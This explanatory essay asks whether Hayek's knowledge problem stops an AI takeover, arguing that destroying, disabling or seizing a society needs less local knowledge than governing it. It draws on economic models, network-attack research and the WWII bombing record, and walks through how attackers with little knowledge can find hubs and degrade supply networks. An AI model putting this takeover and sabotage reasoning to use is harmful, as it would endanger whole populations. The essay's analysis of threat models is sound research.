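# Whether seizing or destroying needs far less local knowledge than governing

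## What is local knowledge, and why might it limit an AI takeover?

The knowledge problem is an argument in economics about the limits of central planning, best known from the economist Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that no single authority could run an economy well, because the facts it would need are scattered among millions of people and change every day. He had socialist planning boards in mind. Economists now ask whether artificial intelligence could succeed where those boards failed, and at least one writer on AI has used the argument to claim that no AI can take over the world, because no single mind can know enough to run it.

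Running a society may well take an enormous amount of local knowledge, but wrecking it, killing the people in it or capturing its government could take much less. How much less is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one act to the next. The aftermath also matters, because an AI that had won would still need electricity and spare parts.

### Hayek's argument

The essay belongs to a long debate about socialism. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owned every factory and machine, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices, and without prices a planner could not tell a sensible production plan from a wasteful one. Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) observes that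 Lange's proposal was in effect already an algorithm, in which the board looks at the stocks, updates a list of prices, and lets the factories react.

Hayek argued that an economic planner never gets the information needed to calculate how resources should be used. If the planner did know every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, only a problem of pure logic would remain, of a kind computers are good at. The known solution is to move goods around until the rate at which any two can replace each other is the same in all their uses. Suppose a tonne of steel can replace two tonnes of timber in one workshop and three in another. Moving a tonne of steel from the first workshop to the second frees three tonnes of timber there. The first needs only two of them to replace its steel, so one tonne is left over.

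Hayek allowed that a group of well-chosen experts might hold the best available scientific knowledge. But he thought a great deal of useful knowledge concerns what he called the particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine that stands half idle, a worker whose skill is going to waste, or surplus stock that could tide a firm over a break in supply. One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living by filling the empty or half-empty journeys of tramp steamers, cargo ships that sail no fixed route. Knowing that a ship has space is useful only to someone who can act on it before the ship leaves.

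Such circumstances keep changing, so a planner cannot learn them once and be done. Hayek even claimed that economic problems arise only because of change. Goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. Even a large, highly mechanised plant needs roof tiles, stationery and many other things that it cannot make for itself, and the plans for running it depend on those things being readily available in the market.

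A central office can't solve this problem with statistics either. A total combines items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences. For example, a report that counts forty lorries doesn't show that six of them are on the wrong side of a flooded river.

So the decisions have to go to the people on the spot. That creates a problem of its own, because people on the spot know little about the rest of the economy, and here prices come in. Hayek's example is tin. Somewhere a new use for tin turns up, or a source of supply disappears. The price rises. Everyone who uses tin now has a reason to use less of it, and nobody needs to know which of the two things happened. A few people who do know of the gap move supplies to fill it, others switch to substitutes for tin, still others to substitutes for the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people end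 up adjusting in the right direction when perhaps only a handful know the cause. (The same process works when the source of supply disappears because somebody blew it up, which is one reason that attacks on economies often do less harm than the attacker hoped.)

Hayek granted that a single mind holding all the information might conceivably reach the same result. But he questioned whether the information could get to that mind in time, which a faster computer does not by itself ensure.

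### Local, tacit and general

Discussions of Hayek tend to mix up three kinds of knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a farmer who knows that a certain field drains badly in its southeast corner. This is a clear case of *local knowledge* because the farmer can state it in one sentence and it is useless on any other farm.

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher of science, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Cyclists stay upright through tiny steering corrections that few of them could describe, and reading a description would not teach anyone to ride. The skill is not local, since it works on any street. The physics of why a bicycle stays up is instead *general know-how*, which a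 person can learn from a textbook and which holds for every bicycle.

A person's judgement often mixes local and tacit knowledge. Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong as a local business owner asks for more time on a loan. She is relying partly on what she knows of the man and the town, and partly on a trained sense for posture and rhythm of speech that she could not put into words.

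The distinction matters for AI because each kind of knowledge is hard to acquire for different reasons. Large language models have already absorbed a lot of general know-how from books. A machine can sometimes pick up tacit skill by practice or from recordings of people at work. Self-driving cars now exist, even though Polanyi may have been right that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute answers that driving is a narrow physical task, unlike reading people's intentions. That may be right, but confident claims about what machines can never learn have often been wrong.

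Local facts pose a more mundane problem, because a person or sensor has to be there to notice them, and they go stale. Hayek wrote in 1952, in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3803* (2022), that a merchant can never acquire this sort of knowledge once and for all, and that it may partly consist of a technique for finding out such circumstances. So an AI that arrived knowing nothing about a place might still be very good at learning what it needed.

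### Does AI change Hayek's answer?

People have long hoped that computers could plan an economy. In a 1967 essay, Lange suggested that an electronic computer could solve the market's equations in less than a second. AI has revived the question, which remains open. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu recently asked whether AI undermines the main case against planning.

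Many economists say that no amount of computing power would give a central planner the local knowledge it lacks. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that people discover their preferences and resources by acting, so there is no finished stock of data for an AI to collect. In an example he borrows from the economist Lynne Kiesling, most people can't say how much they would pay for a can of sparkling water until they are in a specific situation, such as standing next to a free fountain in an airport or having just walked five miles in the heat. Cosmos Institute makes the same point about new products. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. In July 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Cafe Hayek (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines also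 blamed the failure of planning on "the nature of productive knowledge" rather than on too little intelligence.

This is a good argument against a planner who computes from old records, but a weaker one against a planner who runs experiments. Morita did not have the data either, and he found out by selling the product. Davidson also relies on the claim that language models cannot generalise beyond their training data. That was a judgement about the models of 2023, and the point about discovery does not depend on it.

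The most developed case for reopening the question is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain, and ask who should own the ovens. Ownership matters because it affects effort. A manager who owns her café keeps something if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. On the other side, headquarters can coordinate the two cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of that return, before any multiplying, that she could realise alone. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if

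λ > 1 + 3α.

(The 3 arises because the model divides the proceeds by giving what a manager can produce alone three times the weight of what she produces in a pair with headquarters.) If a manager could realise half the return alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 2.5.

Hayek's point enters as a restriction. If the manager's local knowledge cannot leave her head, the ovens are no use to headquarters without her, the gains from coordination disappear, and she should own them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI lifts the restriction by turning such knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy, which brings the inequality back into force. They also allow for limited attention. If headquarters can keep track of only K out of N sites, the condition becomes

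λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If there are two cafés, α is one half, and there is enough attention for only one café, coordination would have to multiply the return more than fivefold. More processing power raises K and reduces the multiple required.

They also give examples of firms that centralized decisions. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987 and decided centrally what each would stock. But each is a single firm that buys and sells in markets. Davidson, following the economist Murray Rothbard, thinks firms can plan only because markets outside them supply the prices, and the café model doesn't show otherwise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also say local decisions keep their advantage in rare situations with little data, over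 distances where signals arrive too late, and in periods of turbulence, which would presumably include an AI takeover.

In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Heng-fu Zou takes a middle view. Zou accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, such as in logistics and monitoring, but concludes that Hayek's argument survives. The knowledge problem could only limit a takeover if the pessimists are right that an AI could not run an economy, so we can assume here that they are.

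### From planning to takeover

A *misaligned AI* pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out and then disputes the standard worry that machine learning will tend to produce systems with goals other than the ones people trained them for, and that such systems, if capable enough, could take control of the future away from humans. *Takeover* here means that an AI, or a group of people using one, gains control over humanity's future in a way humans cannot reverse.

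In late 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee applied Hayek's ideas to AI takeover in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI. He argues that most important tasks depend on knowledge, unlike chess, where everything relevant is on the board and better algorithms and more computing power always make a stronger player. Knowledge of one subject is little help with another, so knowing French literature doesn't help someone build a better rocket. Millions of people and organisations hold much of the important knowledge in their heads and private databases. Lee compares those who fear a superintelligent AI to the socialists Hayek criticised, who treated the economy as a giant chessboard. He expects many AIs with different strengths, none of them able to take over.

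Reduced to its Hayekian core, the inference runs:

1. To take over the world, an AI would have to direct it.
2. Directing the world takes local knowledge that no single mind can gather.
3. So no AI can take over the world.

The reply denies the first step, which treats takeover as a kind of governing. Humans could lose control of their future in other ways, for example if they all died.

The reply does not answer all of Lee's argument. He also stresses trial and error. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb, and Lee thinks the weapons in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenarios, such as swarms of tiny robots, would similarly take years of physical testing and a lot of human help. He expects armies and arms makers to keep what they know from a rogue AI, too. An AI that only wants to destroy would face both obstacles, because it would still need weapons.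 When Lee interviewed him, Bostrom answered that a smarter designer could choose a design that works despite what the designer doesn't know. A reader's comment under the Understanding AI essay adds that the AI could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough to finish before humans stopped it. Another comment in the same thread raises a difficulty with gathering knowledge by asking for it, since a company would probably notice if a stranger began asking its staff oddly specific questions.

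### Four acts

*Destroying* means killing people or wrecking what they depend on, regardless of what still works afterwards. *Disabling* means stopping a chosen system from working while leaving others intact. *Seizing* means gaining command of a society's government or forces while the society survives. *Governing* means keeping a society and its economy working over time and directing what they produce.

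Someone who wants to destroy a country's railway can blow up bridges more or less at random, with only a map for local knowledge, although repair crews may rebuild the bridges within months. Stopping the coal trains for a week while the passenger trains keep running takes knowledge of signals, sidings and spare locomotives. Seizing the railway requires knowing whose orders the dispatchers will follow, and this local knowledge can be hard to get because people may hide their loyalties. Governing the railway, which is the kind of task Hayek's essay is about, means getting the right wagons to the right yard every morning, even when two drivers are sick and there is a landslip on the branch line.

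The economist Daron Acemoglu gives another example in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He doubts that AI could replace dispersed knowledge, but he also remarks that the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s did not come from a failure to compute the right allocations. Stalin had enough information, and he used it to take as much grain as he could. Taking the grain evidently required less knowledge than feeding the country would have. Still, Stalin already commanded a state with officials in the villages, so the case doesn't show how much an outsider would need to know to get into his position.

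The acts can also follow one another. After seizing a government, an AI would have to decide how much of the governing to leave to the people already doing it. If it destroyed humanity, it would have no one to leave the work to and would have to keep its own power stations running.

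## Why should breaking a system take less knowledge than running it?

In the railway example, the saboteur needed only a map, while the manager had to know about sick drivers and a landslip. The general argument behind the example runs:

1. Far more arrangements of a system's parts fail than work.
2. Running the system means getting every essential part right, while one wrong part is enough to break it.
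3. Running the system means keeping up with change indefinitely, while breaking it can take a single day.

All of this is roughly true. But real systems have spare parts and repair crews, and attackers often want something more particular than wreckage.

### More ways to fail than to work

Suppose a machine works only if its ten different parts are in one particular order, out of 3,628,800 possible orders. Someone who doesn't know that order will almost certainly break the machine by shuffling the parts at random, but would need millions more shuffles, on average, to fix it. The psychologist Steven Pinker draws the same lesson from physics in Edge's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, writing that there are "so many more ways for things to go wrong than to go right".

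We can measure the knowledge needed by counting yes-or-no questions. If a fraction f of all arrangements would serve someone's purpose, finding one takes about log₂(1/f) answers. The mechanic needs about 22 answers to find the working order, while the vandal needs almost none because nearly any arrangement serves his purpose.

The vandal's advantage in this counting argument depends on not caring what breaks, though. Suppose a town has ten districts, each with or without power, which makes 1,024 possible combinations. Someone who wants a blackout somewhere can accept 1,023 of them. Someone who wants the fourth district dark and the other nine lit can accept only one, as can the engineer who wants all ten lit, so both must get all ten districts right.

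It also doesn't account for how far each arrangement is from the present one. Nobody can rearrange a whole economy at once. An attacker changes a few things in a working system, so the question is whether a few changes are enough to break it.

### One bad part

A model from development economics suggests that a single change might be enough. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production on this idea. A product requires n tasks, and the quality q of each task is the share of the product's full value that survives it. Expected output is

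E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

where k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone performs perfectly. The important part is the bracket, in which the qualities multiply. With 100 tasks at a quality of 0.99 each, the product keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its full value. At 0.95 each it keeps less than 0.01. If 99 tasks go perfectly and one has a quality of zero, the output is zero.

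So a manager has to see that a hundred things go well, while a saboteur who can ruin any one of them doesn't need to understand the other 99. The effects of partial damage also multiply. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, cuts production by 75%. He also considers tasks done in sequence, where a late mistake destroys more value than an early one. A saboteur who knew the sequence could do more harm with the same effort, but one who didn't could still do a lot of damage.

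Other economists have found Kremer's multiplication useful, but nobody in this literature was studying sabotage. Kremer wanted to explain facts such as the huge income gaps between countries, and he grants that each of these facts may have several causes. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* treats a production chain as only as strong as its weakest link, and adds that problems spread between firms because they buy inputs from one another. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model work as a sequence of interdependent steps to study which steps firms hand over to AI, and find that existing patterns of automation fit the model.

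The model also limits this effect, because qualities multiply only within a single production chain, where Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Firms can copy the whole chain as often as they like, so if a saboteur ruins one restaurant, the diners can go to another. Trade similarly lets an economy get around a bottleneck at home. Kremer thinks this is harder for electricity, water and transport, where a country often has to rely on its own supply.

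### What spare capacity costs an attacker

Suppose a country has 1,000 facilities. Only ten of them matter to a vital service, and any seven of those ten can keep it going. An attacker who knows which ten they are has to disable four to stop the service.

What about an attacker who knows nothing and strikes at random, never hitting the same place twice? Put the 1,000 facilities in random order. The ten vital ones divide the other 990 into eleven groups, counting the group before the first and the group after the last, and the average size of each group is 90. So the first vital facility turns up on average at the 91st strike, and the fourth at strike

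4 × 1001/11 = 364.

Luck matters a good deal here, and anything from about 230 to 500 strikes would be unremarkable.

| What the attacker knows | Average number of strikes |
|---|---|
| Which ten facilities matter | 4 |
| A list of 100 that includes the ten | 37 |
| Nothing | 364 |

An attacker with no knowledge of which sites matter needs, on average, 91 times as many strikes as an informed one. Adding spare capacity doesn't change that ratio. If the service needed all ten facilities, the informed attacker would need one strike and the ignorant one an average of 91. Even rough knowledge helps a lot, because the attacker with the list of 100 can't tell which facilities on it are vital but still needs only a tenth as many strikes as the ignorant one.

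So in destruction, force can replace knowledge. Someone able to hit all 1,000 facilities needs to know only where they are. But an attack with 364 strikes takes more weapons than one with four, and unless the strikes all land at once, the defenders will notice long before the end.

### How good does the map have to be?

How much an attacker gains from knowing the targets also depends on how the system is connected. Physicists study this by treating a system as a network of nodes joined by links and removing nodes until it falls apart. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Most nodes in the first network had about the same number of links, while the second had a few hubs with many links.

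When Albert and colleagues removed 5% of the nodes at random from the network with hubs, the typical path between the remaining nodes stayed as short as before, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled its length. In the evenly wired network, removing 5% of the nodes did about the same harm whichever nodes they chose. They also tested a late-1990s map of the internet, which had hubs, and it broke up once they had removed about 3% of the nodes, starting with the best connected.

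An attacker who sees only a few nodes of a network at a time can do nearly as well as one with a full map. *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* (Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker who repeatedly looks at a few randomly chosen nodes and removes the best connected of them. The paper is mainly about vaccination, where removing a node means immunising a person, but the mathematics is the same. For an evenly wired network with an average of four links per node, its equations imply that an attacker who picks nodes at random has to remove 75% of them to break the network up. An attacker with a complete map has to remove about 36%, and one who sees ten nodes at a time about 39%. Where hubs dominate, the attacker has to see somewhat more nodes at a time to do nearly as well as one with a full map, but that number grows only with the logarithm of the network's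 size.

Removing 39% of a million nodes at ten glances each takes 3.9 million glances, or nearly four for every node in the network. The attacker doesn't have to compare all the nodes at once, but still needs somebody or something on the spot to count links.

A better search method can reduce even that knowledge. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* proposes choosing a node at random and then choosing one of its neighbours at random, which requires no map of the network and no count of anyone's links. Because hubs have many links, this method finds them far more often than choosing nodes purely at random would. It replaces much of the local knowledge an attacker would otherwise need, although the attacker still has to learn who the first node's neighbours are.

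Another way to do without a map is to weaken everything slightly. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, study an economy in which each product needs m essential inputs, each firm has n possible suppliers for each input, and each supply relationship works with probability x. If a fraction r of the suppliers can produce, then a firm can produce with probability

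R(r) = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ.

The inner part, 1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ, is the chance that at least one supplier of a given input delivers. It is raised to the power m because the firm needs all m inputs, as in Kremer's model. The suppliers have suppliers of their own, so in a very long supply chain r must settle at a value where R(r) = r.

Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If each supply relationship works with probability x = 0.85, about 86% of firms keep running, but if x falls below 0.844, production collapses to zero. In this model, scattered failures do little harm, while a small worsening of every relationship at once can be disastrous. Elliott and colleagues suggest that weaker contract enforcement institutions or a squeeze on business credit could have this effect. An attacker who could cause either would not need to know which firms are vital.

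It would take luck, though, or a good idea of how close the economy already was to collapse. If x starts at 0.95, the same fall of 0.01 only reduces the share of working firms from 99.4% to 99.1%. But Elliott and colleagues find that firms weighing only their own costs can leave the network right at the point of collapse, under a range of conditions in which a sensible planner never would.

### Can force replace knowledge in governing?

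A ruler who doesn't know how to run a system well could try running many copies of it. Suppose quality in Kremer's chain of 100 tasks is the chance that each task goes perfectly. At 0.99 per task, the chain succeeds 37% of the time, so setting up ten copies would be wasteful but possible, and would give the ruler about a 99% chance that at least one worked. At 0.95 per task, the ruler would need nearly 800 copies for the same chance.

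Copying each task takes much less work than copying the whole chain to get the same reliability. If each of 100 tasks has a 95% chance of success, allowing two attempts at each raises the chance of completing them all from 0.6% to 78%. But somebody has to know the work well enough to tell which attempt succeeded.

The larger problem is that this arithmetic assumes mistakes are independent. A ruler who doesn't know that a bridge is down will send all ten convoys to the same river. Ignorance tends to produce the same error in every copy, and then extra copies don't help. A blind attacker avoids this problem because random strikes are independent and only a few have to land in the right place.

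A ruler could also manage with much less knowledge by settling for simple products, but would be poorer. In Kremer's model, firms choose how complicated their methods are, as when a farmer either scatters seed or builds terraces and digs irrigation ditches. If each task has a 95% chance of being done correctly, a ten-task product succeeds 60% of the time, and a product with fewer tasks succeeds more often.

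The ruler can also use threats to make the people who have the knowledge keep using it. This may be the nearest thing to brute force in governing. But the ruler still needs their knowledge, and people under threat have reason to hide what they know.

### Damage that lasts

Governing also lasts longer. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proved, under broad conditions, that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. In a related version, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, the regulator also needs enough variety, meaning enough different responses for the disturbances it will meet. A thermostat that controls only a heater, for example, can handle a cold night but not a heatwave. A regulator may also stop fitting its system when the system changes.

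The theorem is about the best regulators, and a mediocre one might work with a much cruder model. Still, an attacker needs at most a model of the system as it is on the day of the attack.

One bad day seldom brings down a government, so multiplying daily success rates makes governing look far too hard. By that calculation, a ruler who gets each day right with probability 0.999 has less than a 3% chance of ten years without a bad one. The physician Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that complex systems always contain flaws and "run as broken systems". They keep going because they have back-ups and because the people who work in them adapt from moment to moment. On his account, a catastrophe takes several small failures together.

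This is a serious objection to the idea that one faulty part is enough to break a system. It is weaker for deliberate attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can make several failures coincide. But Cook also thinks it is hard to see in advance how such flaws would contribute to an accident. An attacker trying to bring down a system with a few well-chosen faults would presumably have the same difficulty, and an outsider would have more. The alternative to choosing faults carefully is to use more force.

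The repairs that make up for a ruler's mistakes also undo an attacker's work. So we should distinguish momentary damage, which stops a system until people mend it or find a way round, from lasting damage, which keeps it stopped. In the example of the 1,000 facilities, four good hits stop the service. If crews take a month to repair each facility, the informed attacker has to make about four strikes every month to keep the service down.

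A blind attacker would need about 670 strikes a month just to keep four of the ten vital facilities out of action on average. At that rate, each facility is hit about twice every three months, including strikes when it is already out of action. Even then, the service would come back whenever the repair crews got lucky.

The informed attacker also has to keep up with changing local circumstances, much as Hayek's planner does. Crews may finish early in one place, or move the work to a facility that didn't matter before, which makes the original list of ten out of date. The defenders will usually learn of these changes first. The attacker doesn't need to track them if the attack also destroys the means of repair, for instance by killing the crews or wrecking the plants that make their spare parts.

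Breaking a system is harder if the attacker wants to keep part of it working. Suppose the attacker hopes to use fifty of the 1,000 facilities afterwards, none of them among the vital ten. On average, 364 blind strikes will hit 18 of the fifty. If the attacker knows which fifty they are, it can avoid them, and the average number of strikes needed falls slightly, to 346. But those strikes hit more than a third of the other facilities, and the fifty need fuel, parts and workers from outside. To keep them running, the attacker has to know who supplies them and who supplies those suppliers, or rely on people who can find substitutes.

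## How much have attackers needed to know to disable an economy or a plant?

An attacker who knows which facilities matter can stop a service with far fewer strikes than one who bombs at random. American air planners tried to use this advantage against Germany in the Second World War, and the US government then sent investigators to find out how well it had worked.

### The industrial web

In the 1930s, instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School taught that a modern economy is an industrial web in which each industry depends on many others, so bombers could stop all of it by destroying a few well-chosen factories. Haywood Hansell, who taught there, later recalled a flood in Pittsburgh that encouraged this view. It had closed a factory that made one kind of spring used in propellers, and without that spring much of the American aircraft industry could not deliver finished planes.

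In August 1941 Hansell helped write a plan for war with Germany that listed 154 targets, most of them power stations, transport links and oil plants. Some information was easy to get. According to Hansell, American banks that had lent money for German power stations still had the drawings. But a list of factories doesn't show how much stock their customers hold, what they could use instead, or how quickly they could rebuild. German managers knew these things for their own plants, and possibly nobody knew them for the whole economy.

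### Ball bearings

Ball bearings looked like an ideal target. Almost every machine with turning parts needed them, and about half of Germany's supply came from factories around one town, Schweinfurt.

The raids on Schweinfurt are unusually well documented because the US Strategic Bombing Survey sent about 300 civilians and 850 soldiers into Germany behind the Allied armies. They inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders. The survey's summary report, reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987), describes two large raids. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 were lost. In September the town made only 35% as many bearings as before the raid. On 14 October, 228 bombers attacked again. German fighters and anti-aircraft guns shot down 62 and damaged another 138. The Americans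 could not sustain losses at that rate and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

The Germans put one official in charge of recovery and let him requisition any men and materials he wanted. He spread bearing production over more sites. Many of the machine tools had survived under the wrecked roofs. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearing, and factories used up their large stocks. By the autumn of 1944 bearing production was back to its old level, despite further raids. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

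The planners were right that Germany could not fight without bearings, and they knew where the bearings came from. But they misjudged how many bearings German industry could do without and how fast it could recover. Their defenders can argue that the raids were too few. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that repeated attacks on all the bearing factories at once would have stopped arms production within about four months. He may have been right, but that would have required a much larger operation than the theory implied.

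The attack on aircraft factories went the same way. In the last week of February 1944 American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on them, and within weeks the Allies had hit every aircraft plant they knew of in Germany. Yet the German air force accepted more new planes in March than in January. It reportedly accepted 39,807 in 1944 as a whole, against 15,596 in 1942, before the attacks began. (The German air force collapsed anyway, mainly because American escort fighters were shooting down its planes and experienced pilots.)

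British bombers meanwhile attacked whole cities, which required far less knowledge, after trying to hit particular plants at night and failing to find them often enough. The Survey estimated that Allied bombing of all kinds destroyed or badly damaged a fifth of Germany's homes, killed at least 305,000 people and left 7.5 million homeless. This destruction supports the claim that wrecking takes little local knowledge. But until the autumn of 1944 the city raids did not much affect arms production, which kept rising. Output in a bombed city usually recovered within a few weeks, partly because the factories tended to be on the outskirts, away from the worst of the damage.

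Germany also had a lot of slack. Many factories worked a single shift, and shops and households had large stocks of consumer goods. A country without that slack would presumably have suffered more from the same bombs.

### Oil, railways and the power stations nobody bombed

The bombers eventually disabled the German economy. In May 1944 they turned to the synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal and were Germany's only source of aviation fuel. The plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September.

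Disabling Germany's oil plants took persistence more than detailed knowledge. The largest plant, at Leuna, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid. The Allies attacked it 22 times in all, returning whenever it recovered, with 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs. Its output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. The Germans used as many as 350,000 men to repair and move the oil plants, but unlike bearing factories, the plants were too big and complicated to break up and scatter. The oil plants also made much of the nitrogen and methanol used in explosives, and the army ended up filling shells partly with rock salt.

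The Survey judged that the attack on railways and canals did the most damage. Trains carried about three-quarters of Germany's freight and barges nearly all the rest. Much of it was coal, which powered industry and the locomotives. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. The bombers never attacked Ford's lorry factory in Cologne, but it had to cut production sharply because they had hit its suppliers and power supply.

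This is fairly good evidence that an attacker can disable an economy without knowing much about individual firms. The Allies did not need to know what was in each wagon, but they did need enormous force. They dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944, compared with 150,700 in all of 1943. Only about a fifth of the bombs they aimed at precise targets over the war landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Germany was also losing territory to several armies at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the bombing would have achieved alone.

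A single attack occasionally disabled a plant permanently. A raid on 6 August 1944 knocked out the Opel lorry factory at Brandenburg, which never recovered. But the Survey concluded that no single attack permanently shut down an entire indispensable industry.

The Survey found that Germany's power grid had been in a precarious state since the start of the war, and secret minutes recorded German officials' fear that the Allies would find out. Power stations had been high on the planners' 1941 list, but the Allies never made them a main target, partly because they came to believe, wrongly, that Germany could make up losses in one region by switching power from another.

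So a false belief about spare capacity protected the grid for years. Even a correct belief would not have given planners a handful of vital targets, because the five large stations the Survey considered together held only 8% of the country's generating capacity. Removing more than half of that capacity would have meant destroying 95 plants. The Survey thought such attacks would have seriously affected war production, but nobody tested this, and the planners had been just as confident about ball bearings.

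### Why missing parts matter less than they seem to

The economist Mancur Olson tried to explain these disappointments in a 1962 article, *The economics of target selection for the Combined Bomber Offensive*. According to a column at VoxEU, his answer was *substitution*, the replacement of a lost input with something else. Germany had been using much of its ball bearing supply where plain bearings would do. When the supply fell, users switched to plain bearings wherever they could and kept the ball bearings for uses that required them.

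Olson criticised target-selection models, such as the economist Wassily Leontief's, that assume industries always use inputs in fixed proportions. In these models, if a lorry needs 40 bearings, halving the supply of bearings halves the output of lorries, because nothing can replace them. Olson thought that whether a good is essential depends on its use at the margin, not on what kind of good it is.

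A standard formula in economics shows how much this matters. Suppose an input accounts for a share α of all costs, and an attack leaves a fraction x of it while everything else stays available. The fraction of output that remains is

Y = [αx^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily users can switch. If σ is 0.1, a 10% rise in the input's relative price makes users cut its share in the mix by only about 1%. For an input that accounts for 1% of costs, the formula gives these losses of output:

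| Share of the input lost | No substitution | Hard to replace (σ = 0.1) | Easy to replace (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 1.2% |

Even a little substitution makes a moderate loss bearable. But the middle column also shows why a deep cut can be ruinous. Once the unimportant uses are gone, every further loss comes out of the important ones. Olson accepted this. According to VoxEU, he thought attacks on supplies fail mainly when the country is rich enough to have many inessential uses for a good and when some of the good still gets through. He gave German oil as an example of a case outside those conditions. Synthetic fuel was already a substitute for oil wells Germany lacked, and bombers had cut its output by about 95%.

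Olson also studied attempts to starve Britain, which before the war got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942 food was being imported at half the rate of the first months of the war, but the average person ate about as many calories as before. Countries that grew most or all of their own food did worse, because they were poorer or had less integrated markets.

An attacker can look up α in published statistics, but σ is much harder to find out. It depends on what thousands of engineers, buyers and cooks would do if they had to, and many of them won't know until they try. The attacker therefore faces the same knowledge problem that Hayek described for central planners.

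### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022 Germany went through something close to an experiment on σ. It had been getting more than half of its imported gas from Russia, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans argued about what would happen if the gas stopped. The head of BASF, the country's largest chemical company, warned that this could destroy the whole economy. *What if? The Economic Effects for Germany of a Stop of Energy Imports from Russia* (2022), by Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues, used models that allowed for a little substitution and forecast a loss of between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such calculations irresponsible.

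Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June and stopped them around the end of August. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann, two of whom had worked on the forecast, reviewed the outcome in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany bought more gas from other countries and cut its own use by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Production fell a lot in the most energy-intensive industries, but total industrial production fell only slightly because firms could often import the products that took the most gas to make. The country had a mild recession.

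It was a somewhat easier test than the one debated in the spring. Germany had months to fill its gas stores, the winter was mild, and the government spent heavily to limit the harm. Moll and colleagues argue that the country would also have coped if the gas had stopped in April, which is plausible but impossible to check now.

Still, some of the pessimists ran German factories, and they were wrong about their own economy. Russia also had local knowledge. Its state gas company had supplied Germany for decades and, through a subsidiary, owned the country's largest gas storage site. It knew how to cut off the gas, but the damage depended on how German firms and households responded.

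### Closed systems and enemies who adapt

The idea of the industrial web outlived the war. By the early 2000s many American officers favoured *effects-based operations*, which meant deciding what effect to have on the enemy as a whole system and then choosing targets to produce it. In 2008 General James Mattis, in *USJFCOM Commander’s Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, told the US Joint Forces Command, which he led, to stop using the method. One of his objections was that it "requires unattainable levels of knowledge about the enemy". He also argued that planners cannot predict how an enemy with a will of its own will react. He blamed the method for some of Israel's troubles in its 2006 war with Hezbollah, because some Israeli officers had come to believe that precise air strikes could paralyse an enemy without much of a ground force.

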